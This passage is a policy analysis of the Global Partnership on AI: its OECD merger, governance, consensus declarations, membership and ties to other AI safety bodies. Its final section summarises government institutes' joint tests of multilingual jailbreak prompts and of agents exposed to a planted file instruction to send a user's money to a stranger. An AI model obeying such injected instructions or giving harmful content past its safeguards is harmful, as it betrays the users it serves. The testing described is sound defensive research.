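One reason for the merger was duplication. GPAI had expert groups on responsible AI and data governance, while the OECD had groups on AI risk and accountability and on data and privacy. Most GPAI members also belonged to the OECD, so they followed two sets of meetings on similar subjects. GPAI's secretariat wrote that a merger would avoid "two separate but overlapping Secretariats". It would also save money. The secretariat put the existing contribution at €54,000 and proposed an annual fee of €20,000, which only members outside the OECD would pay.

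The third weakness was the link between experts and policymakers. The secretariat proposed that the heads of the expert groups attend governments' meetings, and it wanted "continuous exchanges" between the two sides. These proposals suggest that it saw a problem, though it did not say outright that governments were ignoring GPAI's experts. Slovenia's government welcomed the new "bridges" between research and policy.

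This is largely GPAI's own account of its problems. The secretariat that wrote it already worked inside the OECD and was arguing to stay there, so its claims about savings deserve some caution, although the fee did fall to the proposed level.

### The integrated partnership

GPAI's Executive Council, which met below ministerial level, approved the final concept note on 26 June 2024. Ministers had until 28 June to comment in writing, and silence would count as approval. They announced the merger in New Delhi the following week, and GPAI annexed the note to their declaration. The note remains the fullest description of how GPAI is meant to work.

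Ministers meet in the Council, normally once a year. They set the work programme's general direction and endorse decisions that officials have already taken. Under the note, each annual meeting would produce a statement or declaration. Whoever chairs the Council is expected to pay for the meeting, so it depends on a willing host, much as a summit does.

The Plenary, where representatives of every member meet at least twice a year, holds most of the power. It decides the work programme and budget, admits new members, approves reports for publication and chooses the following year's chair or co-chairs, who also lead the Council. Business, trade unions, civil society, technical specialists and the three expert centres take part in the discussions but not the decisions.

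A smaller Steering Group prepares the Plenary's work but cannot take decisions. It can meet as often as once a month and includes interested governments, outside groups and the expert centres, all of which can propose projects.

The merger combined the two expert networks into one community, which the OECD says has more than 500 people. Members nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others to improve the balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. The centres in Montreal (CEIMIA), Paris (Inria) and Tokyo (NICT) are funded by their own countries. They test and pilot projects, which the secretariat is less equipped to do.

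Experts can also work outside the agreed programme, but without money from GPAI's budget and under a separate "affiliated" brand. Members get three weeks to comment on each proposal for such work. A report with the full GPAI logo therefore has governments' approval, while one with the affiliated logo may have only the experts' support.

OECD staff act as the secretariat. They draft papers, organise meetings and carry out the programme, and the OECD's core budget pays for most of this work. The OECD lists eight GPAI members from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Each contributes €20,000 a year, and the total of €160,000 is small for an international secretariat.

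OECD members and non-members take part in GPAI "on equal footing", and citizens of all participating countries were to become eligible for secretariat jobs. This equality is limited because the budget that GPAI's members approve then becomes part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt.

GPAI decides by consensus, at meetings or in writing. Members can therefore keep a phrase out of a text, or accept it and state their own reading of it. GPAI's record of the December 2024 Council in Belgrade includes an example of each. Someone suggested adding a reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, but the chair noted that members were not fully aligned on it and kept to the negotiated text. Another delegation accepted the declaration and recorded in writing how it understood the word "gender".

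### From a proposal to a product

The AI Policy Toolkit, a website that helps governments plan their AI policies, is an example of how a member's idea moves through this structure. The idea came from Costa Rica. Marlon Avalos, an official in its science ministry, said at a forum in June 2025 that Costa Rica had found it hard to turn the OECD AI Principles into policies when it wrote its national strategy. He argued that if a stable country with skilled staff and good connections had this difficulty, others would too (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI an Oecd Toolkit*, 2025).

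Lucia Rossi of the OECD told the same forum that work had started with GPAI's delegates and support from several countries, including Japan, the UK, France and South Korea. OECD ministers also backed the project at their 2025 meeting. Political support from both the OECD and GPAI would have been harder to arrange before the merger.

Under the concept note, the secretariat drafts a proposal for an online tool and takes it to the Steering Group and the Plenary. It revises the proposal in response and shows it to the Plenary again before the launch. Reports go through a stricter process that ends with the Plenary's formal approval.

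The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes how the toolkit was developed. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the developers held workshops in Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Delegates sent written comments in November and December, and 14 interviews with officials and development agency staff followed in early 2026. In February, GPAI's ministers listed the toolkit among the key projects for the partnership's future work. The OECD released the first version at its ministerial meeting in June 2026, about a year after Avalos described the idea publicly.

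The toolkit has a questionnaire that shows a government which policies it has and which it lacks, and a search tool that finds examples from other countries. The main database has 2,297 policy initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions. The first release did not yet include guidance on how to carry out each policy, and the developers had not formally tested the system end to end.

Governments' comments influenced the toolkit's design. After a European delegate objected to yes-or-no answers, the developers added "planned" and "in progress" as answer options. Participants in the workshops and interviews also wanted guidance without a ranking or a compliance check, so the questionnaire gives no scores, and the search tool shows what other countries have done without judging whether it worked. This makes the toolkit easier for governments to accept, but they cannot use it to find out which policies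 are most effective.

The toolkit is also only loosely related to frontier AI safety. Its six sections cover governance, research and investment, energy and computing power, data, adoption, and skills. A country could use it to learn how others have set up an AI oversight body, but not how to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release.

### How a country joins

Croatia began its application in January 2026. The Croatian news site tportal reported that the government had authorised the Ministry of Justice, Public Administration and Digital Transformation to send a letter of intent. The site described GPAI membership as one of the conditions for joining the OECD, which Croatia also wants to do. The minister had also attended a meeting about joining GPAI, according to the ministry's *Minister Habijan attends meeting on joining Global Partnership for Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

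Croatia has to pay €20,000 a year and meet three conditions. It must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show that it plays an active part at home and abroad in promoting responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts who know enough to contribute. The fee should end if Croatia joins the OECD, since it would then contribute to the core budget.

A letter of intent only starts the process. The secretariat examines it and may invite the country to complete an application form, which goes to every member as submitted. In the meantime, the applicant may attend GPAI meetings. Members then decide by consensus, so a single objection keeps a country out. If they agree, the country and the OECD exchange letters to formalize the membership. Croatia was not yet on the OECD's membership list in July 2026.

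Members can interpret the conditions quite freely. Adherence to the Recommendation is easy to check, but no published measure defines what counts as an active role or enough expertise. Countries must keep meeting the conditions after they join, but neither the concept note nor the published rules explain how members would remove one that stopped doing so.

### Current members and China's absence

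An older OECD page lists 44 member countries, and two more joined in February 2026. Malta's economy ministry announced on 13 February that existing members had accepted the country's application (*Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, 2026). Saudi Arabia, which had submitted more than 60 policies to the OECD's AI policy database, announced its membership at the New Delhi summit (Saudi Gazette, *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join Global AI Partnership*, 2026).

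Egypt has since joined, bringing the number of countries to 47. The Egyptian news site صدى البلد, in *مصر تنضم رسميا إلى الشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, reported in November 2026 that Egypt had accepted an invitation from the OECD. Egypt had adhered to the Recommendation in 2021 and had attended GPAI meetings since the 2024 meeting in Belgrade. It is the second African member of GPAI, after Senegal.

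China and Russia do not belong to GPAI. Its agreements therefore exclude China, which has the strongest frontier developers outside the United States. If GPAI agreed a common way to test frontier models, for instance, the Chinese government would have had no part in it and no reason to ask Chinese companies to follow it. The summits have done better at including China, which endorsed the declarations from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are outside GPAI.

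China's absence makes consensus easier in some respects, because all members have accepted principles that refer to human rights and democratic values. China would struggle to join on those terms, because it would have to convince every member, including the United States, that its approach to AI was grounded in human rights.

China has founded its own organisation instead. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). It is based in Shanghai, as Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) reports. About 50 countries had joined by late October, according to Pakistan's foreign minister, who is quoted in *باكستان تنضم إلى منظمة عالمية في الذكاء الاصطناعي تقودها الصين* by the Syrian news agency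 SANA. If that figure is right, the organisation already has about as many members as GPAI.

Countries can belong to both, as Brazil and Serbia do, but this may become harder. Lider's *SAD traži od saveznika da odaberu stranu u AI utrci*, citing Reuters, describes a draft US letter warning partner countries that they would lose their place in a US-led AI coalition if they joined the Chinese-led one. The warning did not cover GPAI membership, and Reuters could not establish when or in what form Washington would send the letter.

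### A partnership body and a summit compared

| | GPAI | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Fixed list; every member must accept a new one | The host invites, and each government decides whether to endorse the text |
| Continuity | The work programme continues between ministers' meetings | Each host sets a new agenda |
| Staff | OECD secretariat, with three nationally funded centres | The host government's own officials |
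| Money | OECD core budget and fees; the chair pays for the Council | The host pays, sometimes with sponsors |
| Decision rule | Consensus of all members | Negotiation, then individual endorsement |
| Level of attention | Ministers and senior officials | Presidents, prime ministers and heads of companies |
| Speed | About a year for the AI Policy Toolkit | Under three months of formal EU preparation for the Paris text |
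| Follow-up | The secretariat reports to the Plenary | Depends on the next host |

The most important difference between GPAI and a summit is probably the decision rule. When the United States and the United Kingdom disliked the Paris statement in 2025, they didn't sign it, and 58 other countries did. In GPAI, either government could have blocked the text. A GPAI declaration therefore has the support of every member, including the United States, but members may have to leave out whatever one of them dislikes. Summit hosts can keep stronger language if they are willing to lose signatures.

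Delegates to the summits are far more senior than those at GPAI meetings. GPAI's list for its Belgrade meeting has confirmed heads of delegation for 36 of its 44 member countries. Eleven of the 36, including those from the UK, Canada and Germany, did not have the title "H.E.", which the list gives to ministers, ambassadors and other senior figures.

Both kinds of forum are slow compared with AI development. A summit has a fixed date, so governments have to finish a text by then, while GPAI can let a project continue until its members are satisfied. GPAI can also move fast when it has to. When its hosting arrangement was about to expire, it took four months to go from choosing the merger to announcing it.

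GPAI's advantage over a summit is clearest when a ministerial meeting does not take place. Slovakia planned a ministerial Council for late November 2025, but it probably did not happen. Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, lists three AI events in Bratislava that week, and none is a GPAI Council. GPAI's officials still held their working meeting in Paris that month. *السعودية تعزز دورها في الاجتماع الخامس للشراكة العالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (جمال, 2026) reports that they met there again seven months later, with Saudi Arabia officially present for the first time.

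This follow-up mostly concerns GPAI's own projects. The Plenary oversees the work programme, but its tasks in the concept note do not include checking whether members have carried out their ministers' declarations domestically. So GPAI is better than a summit at finishing a report or a database, but not necessarily at changing what governments do.

### When the two overlap

India's technology ministry hosted a meeting of GPAI's Council in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit, but it was still a GPAI meeting. The ministers of Singapore and South Korea chaired it because their countries were GPAI's co-chairs for the year, and the discussion was about GPAI's members and work programme. The summit's declaration was a separate text that many more countries backed.

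The location did help, because ministers who might not have travelled for GPAI alone were already in the city. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026) reports that South Korea's minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, also met his Singaporean and Indian counterparts and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy.

The meeting in Paris a year earlier is harder to classify, but it was probably a GPAI meeting in name that mainly served the French summit. Egypt calls it a coordinating ministerial meeting of GPAI members and dates it to February 2025. Serbia and Slovakia, GPAI's co-chairs that year, hosted it with France. Outsourcing Today reports that more than 50 ministers from GPAI, OECD and EU countries took part, and that Romania, which is not a GPAI member, came at France's invitation. GPAI's rules allow non-members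 to attend, so Romania's presence is only weak evidence against its being a GPAI meeting. But the meeting does not appear in the OECD's list of Council declarations, and Emmanuel Macron helped present its conclusions.

Summits can also lead to permanent bodies, though the summit series has not become one itself. In Seoul, leaders stated their ambition to build a network for the science of AI safety. Government testing institutes now work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has members and a task that continues between summits, so it is closer to GPAI than to the summit that prompted it.

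A summit project has a better chance of lasting if an organisation with staff takes it on. At their meeting in New Delhi, GPAI's ministers listed among their key projects a contribution to the summit's Trusted AI Commons and a call for more open-source tools for the OECD's existing catalogue. The OECD secretariat can continue that work after India's officials move to other work.

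## What GPAI's members agreed by consensus

In July 2024, GPAI's ministers agreed a declaration in New Delhi, announcing the merger with the OECD's AI work and acknowledging that advanced AI carries risks, including malicious use. India's government presented the result as a "consensus".

### What consensus means

Consensus requires only that no member objects. Members do not have to vote or speak in favour, so a government that barely accepts a text counts the same as one that wrote much of it. GPAI sent ministers its concept note on the merger under this rule, with silence counting as approval.

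A unanimous vote is a stricter requirement than consensus, because every member has to vote in favour. The Belgrade Declaration of December 2024 went through both procedures. At the meeting, GPAI's delegations supported the draft without a recorded vote. The EU needed more time, according to *Begovic* (2024), a report by the Serbian news agency Tanjug. Its member states then voted in writing, and by 19 December all had voted in favour, according to the Council of the EU. Romania and Bulgaria, which do not belong to GPAI, therefore had a vote on a GPAI text. The Government of Serbia's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration on Artificial Intelligence adopted* announced the formal adoption, with the consent of 44 member states and the EU.

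Politicians often use "consensus" and "unanimity" as if they meant the same thing. Outlook India (2023) reported that India's minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said 29 partner countries had "unanimously adopted" GPAI's declaration of December 2023. The cover page of GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) records only that the Council approved it. Nobody seems to have objected, but a lack of objections shows less support than 29 votes in favour would.

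The AI summits use open signature, so a government that dislikes a text leaves its name off and the others go ahead. A chairs' summary needs only the chairs' agreement. Scientific consensus means that researchers broadly agree on what the evidence shows, and no government can veto it. The Singapore Consensus of 2025, a set of research priorities from AI scientists, is closer to this kind of consensus. When GPAI's ministers agree that advanced AI poses risks, their agreement does not settle the scientific question of how large those risks are.

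### The New Delhi declaration of July 2024, clause by clause

The official announcement, the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024), was mostly about GPAI itself. Its headline is that members had reached a consensus on "the future vision of GPAI". Rediff Money's *GPAI Reaches Consensus on Future Vision* (2024), which carries a news agency report based on that release, gives the risks of AI more prominence, but they were one item in a longer agreement.

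The declaration, published by GPAI (2024), has 19 clauses. The table labels a clause "describes" if ministers state a belief or record something that has already happened, "aspires" if they state an aim without a definite step towards it, and "decides" if the clause changes GPAI or sets a rule for it. A few clauses fit more than one label, and the table gives the most important.

| Clause | Content | Kind |
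|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's potential, and the importance of coordinated efforts to gain its benefits | Describes |
| 2 | Risks of AI, particularly advanced AI | Describes |
| 3 | Shared commitment to trustworthy, human-centric AI | Aspires |
| 4 | Renewed commitment to the OECD and UNESCO Recommendations on AI | Aspires |
| 5 | GPAI's record as a "unique initiative" | Describes |
| 6 | GPAI's identity, and a more diverse membership | Aspires |
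| 7 | Work by members and the secretariat on GPAI's future | Describes |
| 8 | Closer links with the OECD | Aspires |
| 9 | Integrated partnership with the OECD | Decides |
| 10 | Appeal to other countries to join in | Aspires |
| 11 | Dialogue with UN agencies and other organisations | Aspires |
| 12 | Consensus for new members, observers and work priorities | Decides |
| 13 | Equal participation for all members | Decides |
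| 14 | Council, Plenary and Steering Group as governing bodies | Decides |
| 15 | Merger of the two expert communities | Decides |
| 16 | Freedom to develop working methods, by consensus | Decides |
| 17 | GPAI's role in promoting safe AI, and links with other forums | Describes |
| 18 | Continued dialogue and a future where AI is "used for the good of all" | Aspires |
| 19 | Serbia's election as chair | Describes |

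All six clauses that record ministers' decisions are about GPAI itself. Ministers decided who belongs to the partnership, which bodies run it and how those bodies take decisions, but they decided nothing about how anyone should build, test or release an AI system.

The second clause matters most for frontier AI. In it, ministers acknowledged "emerging risks and challenges posed by AI systems, particularly advanced AI systems", and listed ten groups of them. The first group covers safety, security and "potential malicious uses". The others include disinformation, bias, threats to human rights and children's wellbeing, damage to the environment, digital divides and changes to work. They did not define "advanced" or give an example of a malicious use.

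Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit had been far more specific six weeks earlier, when they wrote about biological and chemical weapons and models that evade human oversight. Many of the same governments belonged to GPAI, so they could evidently agree on more detail than the New Delhi clause contains, though perhaps not in a declaration meant mainly to reorganise an institution.

Ministers also called for coordinated effort, but tied the call to AI's benefits. In clause 1, they recognised the importance of coordinated international efforts "towards harnessing the benefits of AI", and in clause 10, they asked other countries to join them in harnessing the potential of safe and trustworthy AI. They came closest to calling for coordination on safety in clause 17, where they considered international cooperation important for promoting safe and secure AI and wanted GPAI's work to fit with other initiatives,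 such as the Bletchley and Seoul summits. They did not propose any joint action against the risks in clause 2.

Clause 12 may have the greatest effect on future safety work. Members must agree on work priorities by consensus, so one government can keep a project on frontier models off the programme long before there are findings to dispute.

### December 2023: safety as an aim, but missing from the risks

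GPAI's ministers had met in New Delhi seven months earlier, six weeks after the Bletchley summit. In their December 2023 declaration, they recognised "the rapid pace of improvement in advanced AI systems" and acknowledged concerns about disinformation, unemployment, transparency and fairness, intellectual property, personal data, human rights and democratic values. These concerns did not include accidents, security or malicious use, although the ministers wrote elsewhere that they wanted AI to be safe and secure. They credited GPAI with contributing to the Bletchley Declaration but did not repeat its warning about catastrophic harm.

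Unlike the two later declarations, the GPAI declaration of 2023 mentions rules that members might make at home. Ministers affirmed their commitment to keep working "within our respective jurisdictions" for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including through regulations, policies and standards "as appropriate". The words "as appropriate" leave each government free to decide against any regulation.

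Ministers also made sustainable agriculture a new priority for GPAI and reaffirmed their dedication to its "independent and unique identity". The following July, they repeated the commitment to independence in clause 6 of their text and announced GPAI's merger with the OECD in clause 9. This gave some members the merger they had wanted, though members who had wanted a separate organisation could still cite the commitment to independence.

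### Belgrade, December 2024: the risks disappear again

In the Belgrade Declaration, the first from the enlarged partnership, ministers committed themselves to promoting safe, secure and trustworthy AI. They called mitigating risks "of critical interest" to GPAI and listed "risk identification and mitigation" among the topics for further analysis, alongside employment, data protection, agriculture and biotechnology. The declaration does not use the phrase "advanced AI", mention malicious use, or describe any risk from a highly capable model.

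GPAI's record of the meeting contains no explanation for this and no mention of a dispute about frontier AI, and the earlier drafts are not public. The ministers may have disagreed, or they may have seen no need to repeat a five-month-old paragraph.

According to the record, the chair left a reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI out of the Belgrade text because members did not all agree on it. Ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to that Recommendation in July, when GPAI still had its old membership of about 29. The Belgrade text had 44 countries and the EU behind it, so more governments could object. The record does not show who objected, and it could have been an older member that had changed its position.

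Officials had finished negotiating by the time ministers met, which left little room for changes. The chair accepted one member's proposal to remove the word "we" from the start of each sentence because it did not affect the substance. Any substantive change would have needed everyone's agreement again.

In the Belgrade declaration, members confirmed that the partnership's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", and committed to "meet again as this grouping in Bratislava". The commitment to meet is the declaration's most specific, and members probably did not keep it. The Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025) describes Slovakia's plan for the Bratislava meeting, which included a session on safe and secure AI, with presentations on a GPAI project about the safety of generative AI and on a monitor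 of AI incidents. No reason for the apparent change of plan is public.

### The co-chairs' summary of February 2026

In their two-page summary of the Council's meeting on 20 February 2026, the co-chairs list projects that ministers "highlighted in their interventions" as priorities. Besides the AI Policy Toolkit and the collection of open-source tools, GPAI (2026) includes four others:

- better tracking of public policy, and live data on computing capacity and investment;
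- a more accessible and widely used reporting framework for the voluntary Hiroshima Process code of conduct;
- further analysis of new developments such as agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision;
- a study of AI's effects on agriculture and other sectors.

The second and third items could be useful for frontier safety. A reporting framework can show what developers say they do about risk, and work on agents is relevant because agents caused several of the incidents that alarmed governments later in the year. But both continue existing work. The summary contains no new pledge on frontier risk and mentions safety only in a general description of GPAI's mission.

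The summary is also an incomplete guide to what ministers thought. The public could not attend the meeting, and the two available accounts differ. According to DigitalToday (2026), South Korea's science ministry said participants had agreed on the importance of making AI systems more accountable, securing stable access to computing infrastructure and carrying out policies more effectively. The summary does not mention accountability, although South Korea's minister was one of its two authors.

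No public source reports that ministers tried and failed to agree a declaration. GPAI's concept note does envisage that the Council will adopt "a statement or declaration" each year, and a summary that members never adopted doesn't clearly meet that expectation. But the co-chairs may have wanted a short, practical document, or thought a second declaration was unnecessary in a week when India was already collecting endorsements for the summit's. A chair's text is also not unusual at the OECD. The OECD (2026) published a Statement of the Chair after its own ministerial meeting in June 2026, where ministers also welcomed a new formal Recommendation on quantum technologies. The form of the document therefore provides very little evidence about whether governments disagreed.

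There is no sign of a later Council text. In June 2026 the OECD's list of adopted declarations still ended with the Belgrade declaration and did not include the co-chairs' summary. GPAI's ministers therefore last jointly acknowledged the malicious use of advanced AI in July 2024, before most of today's frontier models existed.

| | December 2023 | July 2024 | December 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
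| Form | Declaration | Declaration | Declaration | Co-chairs' summary |
| Advanced AI | Rapid progress | Source of particular risk | Absent | Agentic AI, as a subject of analysis |
| Malicious use | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Rules at home | "As appropriate" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Decisions | Agriculture as a priority | Merger and governing rules | Official name and next meeting | None |

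### The lowest-common-denominator argument

A common criticism of consensus is that it reduces every text to what the least willing member will accept. The argument has four steps.

1. Any member can block any sentence.
2. Members differ in how strong a sentence they will accept, and each blocks anything stronger than its own limit.
3. The final sentence is therefore no stronger than the lowest of those limits.
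4. A new member can lower the minimum but can't raise it, so texts get weaker, or at best stay the same, as the group grows.

Suppose three governments are negotiating a sentence on testing frontier models, and the strongest wording each would accept rates 8, 6 and 2 out of 10. Under consensus, the sentence can be no stronger than 2, even though the average limit is above 5. If a fourth government with a limit of 1 joins, the maximum falls to 1. With open signature, the first two governments could publish a sentence rated 6 without the third.

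The first step is true of GPAI, but the second is more doubtful, because a government that blocks too often annoys its partners and may lose their support on something it cares about more. A government can also accept a sentence but limit what it means for itself. In Belgrade, one delegation did this with the word "gender" by adopting the definition in the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, and the word stayed in the declaration for everyone else.

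The declarations give the argument mixed support. They stopped mentioning UNESCO's Recommendation after the membership had grown by about half, as the fourth step predicts. But the list of risks became stronger between December 2023 and July 2024, under the same rule and with roughly the same members. Either members had become willing to accept more, or someone proposed language in July that nobody had proposed before. The minimum that all members will accept depends on what governments want at the time, and events such as the Seoul summit can change it.

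Letting each government choose whether to sign does not guarantee a stronger text either. The New Delhi summit declaration of February 2026 does not refer to risk, although its host could have kept a reference and accepted fewer signatures. A host that wants every major power to sign gives each of them something close to a veto over the text.

### Packages

Governments often negotiate a whole text at once and trade one subject for another, rather than settling each sentence separately as the third step assumes. For example, one government might want strong language on safety and be lukewarm about sharing computing power, while another has the opposite preferences. If they negotiated the two subjects separately, the language on both would end up weak, but when they negotiate them together, each may accept more than it would like on one subject to get what it wants on the other.

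The merger looks like a package of this kind. Members from outside the OECD accepted its secretariat, its AI Recommendation and its rules of procedure. In return, they kept the GPAI name and received a guarantee of equal treatment, which appears in three of the declaration's six deciding clauses. The concept note shows that one unnamed member bargained for this. After the Executive Council met on 4 June 2024, that member asked for clarifications about equal footing and control of the budget, and the secretariat added them.

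This was a substantial agreement, and the least enthusiastic member would probably have preferred to change less. But it concerned how to run GPAI, and there is no evidence that members have ever made a similar trade for stronger commitments on frontier risk. Such a trade is conceivable, since many governments want access to computing power and skills, and a few richer governments could offer it in exchange for support on safety.

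### Vague wording that members specify later

Another defence of consensus is that governments can start with a weak, general phrase, let officials and experts work out what it should mean, and then accept details they would have rejected at the outset. The OECD AI Principles developed somewhat like this when members made the safety principle more specific in 2024.

GPAI's topic of "risk identification and mitigation" left room for the project on generative AI that Slovakia wanted to present in Bratislava. But someone has to propose the detail that vague wording allows, and the other members have to accept it. Consensus is required both when members choose work priorities and when the Plenary approves reports, so a government that accepted a phrase because it was vague can still object when experts try to make it precise. In July 2024 ministers acknowledged "potential malicious uses", and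 neither of the Council's later texts develops the phrase.

### Legitimacy that outlasts a government

Defenders of consensus also argue that it produces agreements that last, because a new government finds it harder to dismiss a text that its own country could have blocked than one that only other countries signed. Dismissing the text is harder still if officials have since built a work programme on it.

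GPAI's merged structure has survived changes of government in two member countries and two changes of chair. The British and American governments that refused to sign the Paris summit's statement both took office after the July 2024 meeting, but the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* still listed both countries as members in July 2026. Agriculture, which India made a priority in 2023, reappeared in the Belgrade Declaration and again in the co-chairs' summary, which came after Singapore and South Korea had taken over as chairs.

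Consensus probably helped these items last, but they also require little of governments. Membership adds almost nothing to what an OECD country already pays, and few ministers would think a study of farming worth opposing. The more demanding language has not lasted as well. The reference to malicious use had disappeared five months after ministers agreed to it, before the new US administration took office, and the promise to work on domestic rules has not reappeared since December 2023.

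## How GPAI connects to other international work on AI safety

Bodies other than GPAI do most of the international work on frontier AI. Scientists assess the evidence, government institutes test models together, and diplomats discuss AI at the United Nations and in a new dialogue between the United States and China. In July 2024 GPAI's ministers wrote that they wanted their work to fit with other initiatives, but did not set up a procedure for this. In this section, a link with GPAI is formal if one body's rules give the other a role, and practical if their staff or experts work together. Bodies with neither kind of link to GPAI share only some of its members.

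### Scientific assessment

The Bletchley summit led to a report on the state of the science, now called the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and about 100 independent experts contribute. Representatives of about 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD advise on the drafts. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

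The International AI Safety Report describes what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well methods for reducing that harm work. The 2025 edition sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. The report does not recommend policies, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may act too late if they wait for strong evidence or adopt unnecessary measures if they act early.

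The OECD, which runs GPAI's secretariat, has a place among the report's advisers. This formally links the report to the OECD but not quite to GPAI, whose members neither commission nor approve the report. China also has a representative among the advisers, so its government can comment on the evidence there, although it has no say in GPAI's reports.

More than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, worked on the Singapore Consensus at a conference in April 2025. The Singapore Consensus groups research priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. According to Digital Watch, the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo said in February 2026 that her government planned a second edition because the field was moving so fast. She also wanted better tools for testing systems in practice.

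Teo had co-chaired GPAI's ministerial meeting that morning. The projects she and her South Korean co-chair listed for GPAI do not include the research priorities in the Consensus, so the two efforts are linked mainly by a shared member whose minister takes an interest in both.

The third assessment comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from different disciplines and regions. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, reports that the panel published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, a week before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. All 193 UN member states supported the resolution that created the panel, giving it broader political support than either of the other two efforts. GPAI has no formal role in the panel, and GPAI ministers have said only that they want a dialogue with UN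 agencies.

GPAI and the OECD could contribute data to all three efforts. A scientific panel could use the OECD's incident monitor to check whether a risk it describes has caused harm yet, and the OECD's policy database to see which countries have acted on it.

### The Network and its joint tests

The Network is the group of government testing institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

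Members changed the Network's mandate as well as its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the UK became the Network's coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", which the British and American governments had already removed from the names of their own institutes.

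Members have published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, and larger groups followed in February and July 2025. The tests were meant mainly to find out how to test models well, and only secondarily to produce results for particular models.

The February exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes took 699 English prompts from public test sets and translated most of them into nine languages, including French, Mandarin Chinese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

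Singapore's institute gave the prompts to two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was safe and relevant. People who knew the language then checked its judgements and overruled those they disagreed with.

Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Mandarin Chinese and Japanese, though both models stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In five languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The judging model was useful for a first check, but people still had to review subtle cases.

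These findings are tentative because the published figures come from one run in each language and most languages had few reviewers. Vij and colleagues also hid which of the two models produced which results, so a ministry could learn from the exercise how to test a model in its own language, but not which model to buy.

In July 2025 the Network tested AI agents in two strands (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the strand on cybersecurity. Singapore's strand had 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages. The agents used simulated software tools, so that an agent that agreed to commit fraud would not actually do so.

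Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only by refusing. Others were harmless requests that exposed the agent to a malicious instruction, such as one in a file to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it ignored the instruction, but failed if it refused the original request. The rest were harmless but unclear, such as sending information to someone who shared a name with several other contacts. The agent could pass these by asking which person the user meant.

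Seah and colleagues tested two unnamed models as agents, a large one whose weights only its developer held and a smaller one that was openly available. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on an automatic judge in those languages could therefore overestimate or underestimate an agent's safety.

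### Who ran the tests

Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of all three exercises to see what each institute had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises. In the agent exercise, France and South Korea ran variations of the tests, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

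There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya's staff began by reviewing answers in Kiswahili and by the third exercise had written ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks, using its own scoring system. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya and Canada wanted this arrangement. Canada's position suggests that money does not fully explain it.

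Membership lets a smaller state such as Kenya add a local risk to an international test, which most countries cannot do. Kenya may still be unable to repeat the test when a new model comes out. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise. The Network has since turned to guidance. Members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first best-practice document, for evaluators outside government and the AI companies. AISI says it covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model, and keep records. Members plan to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

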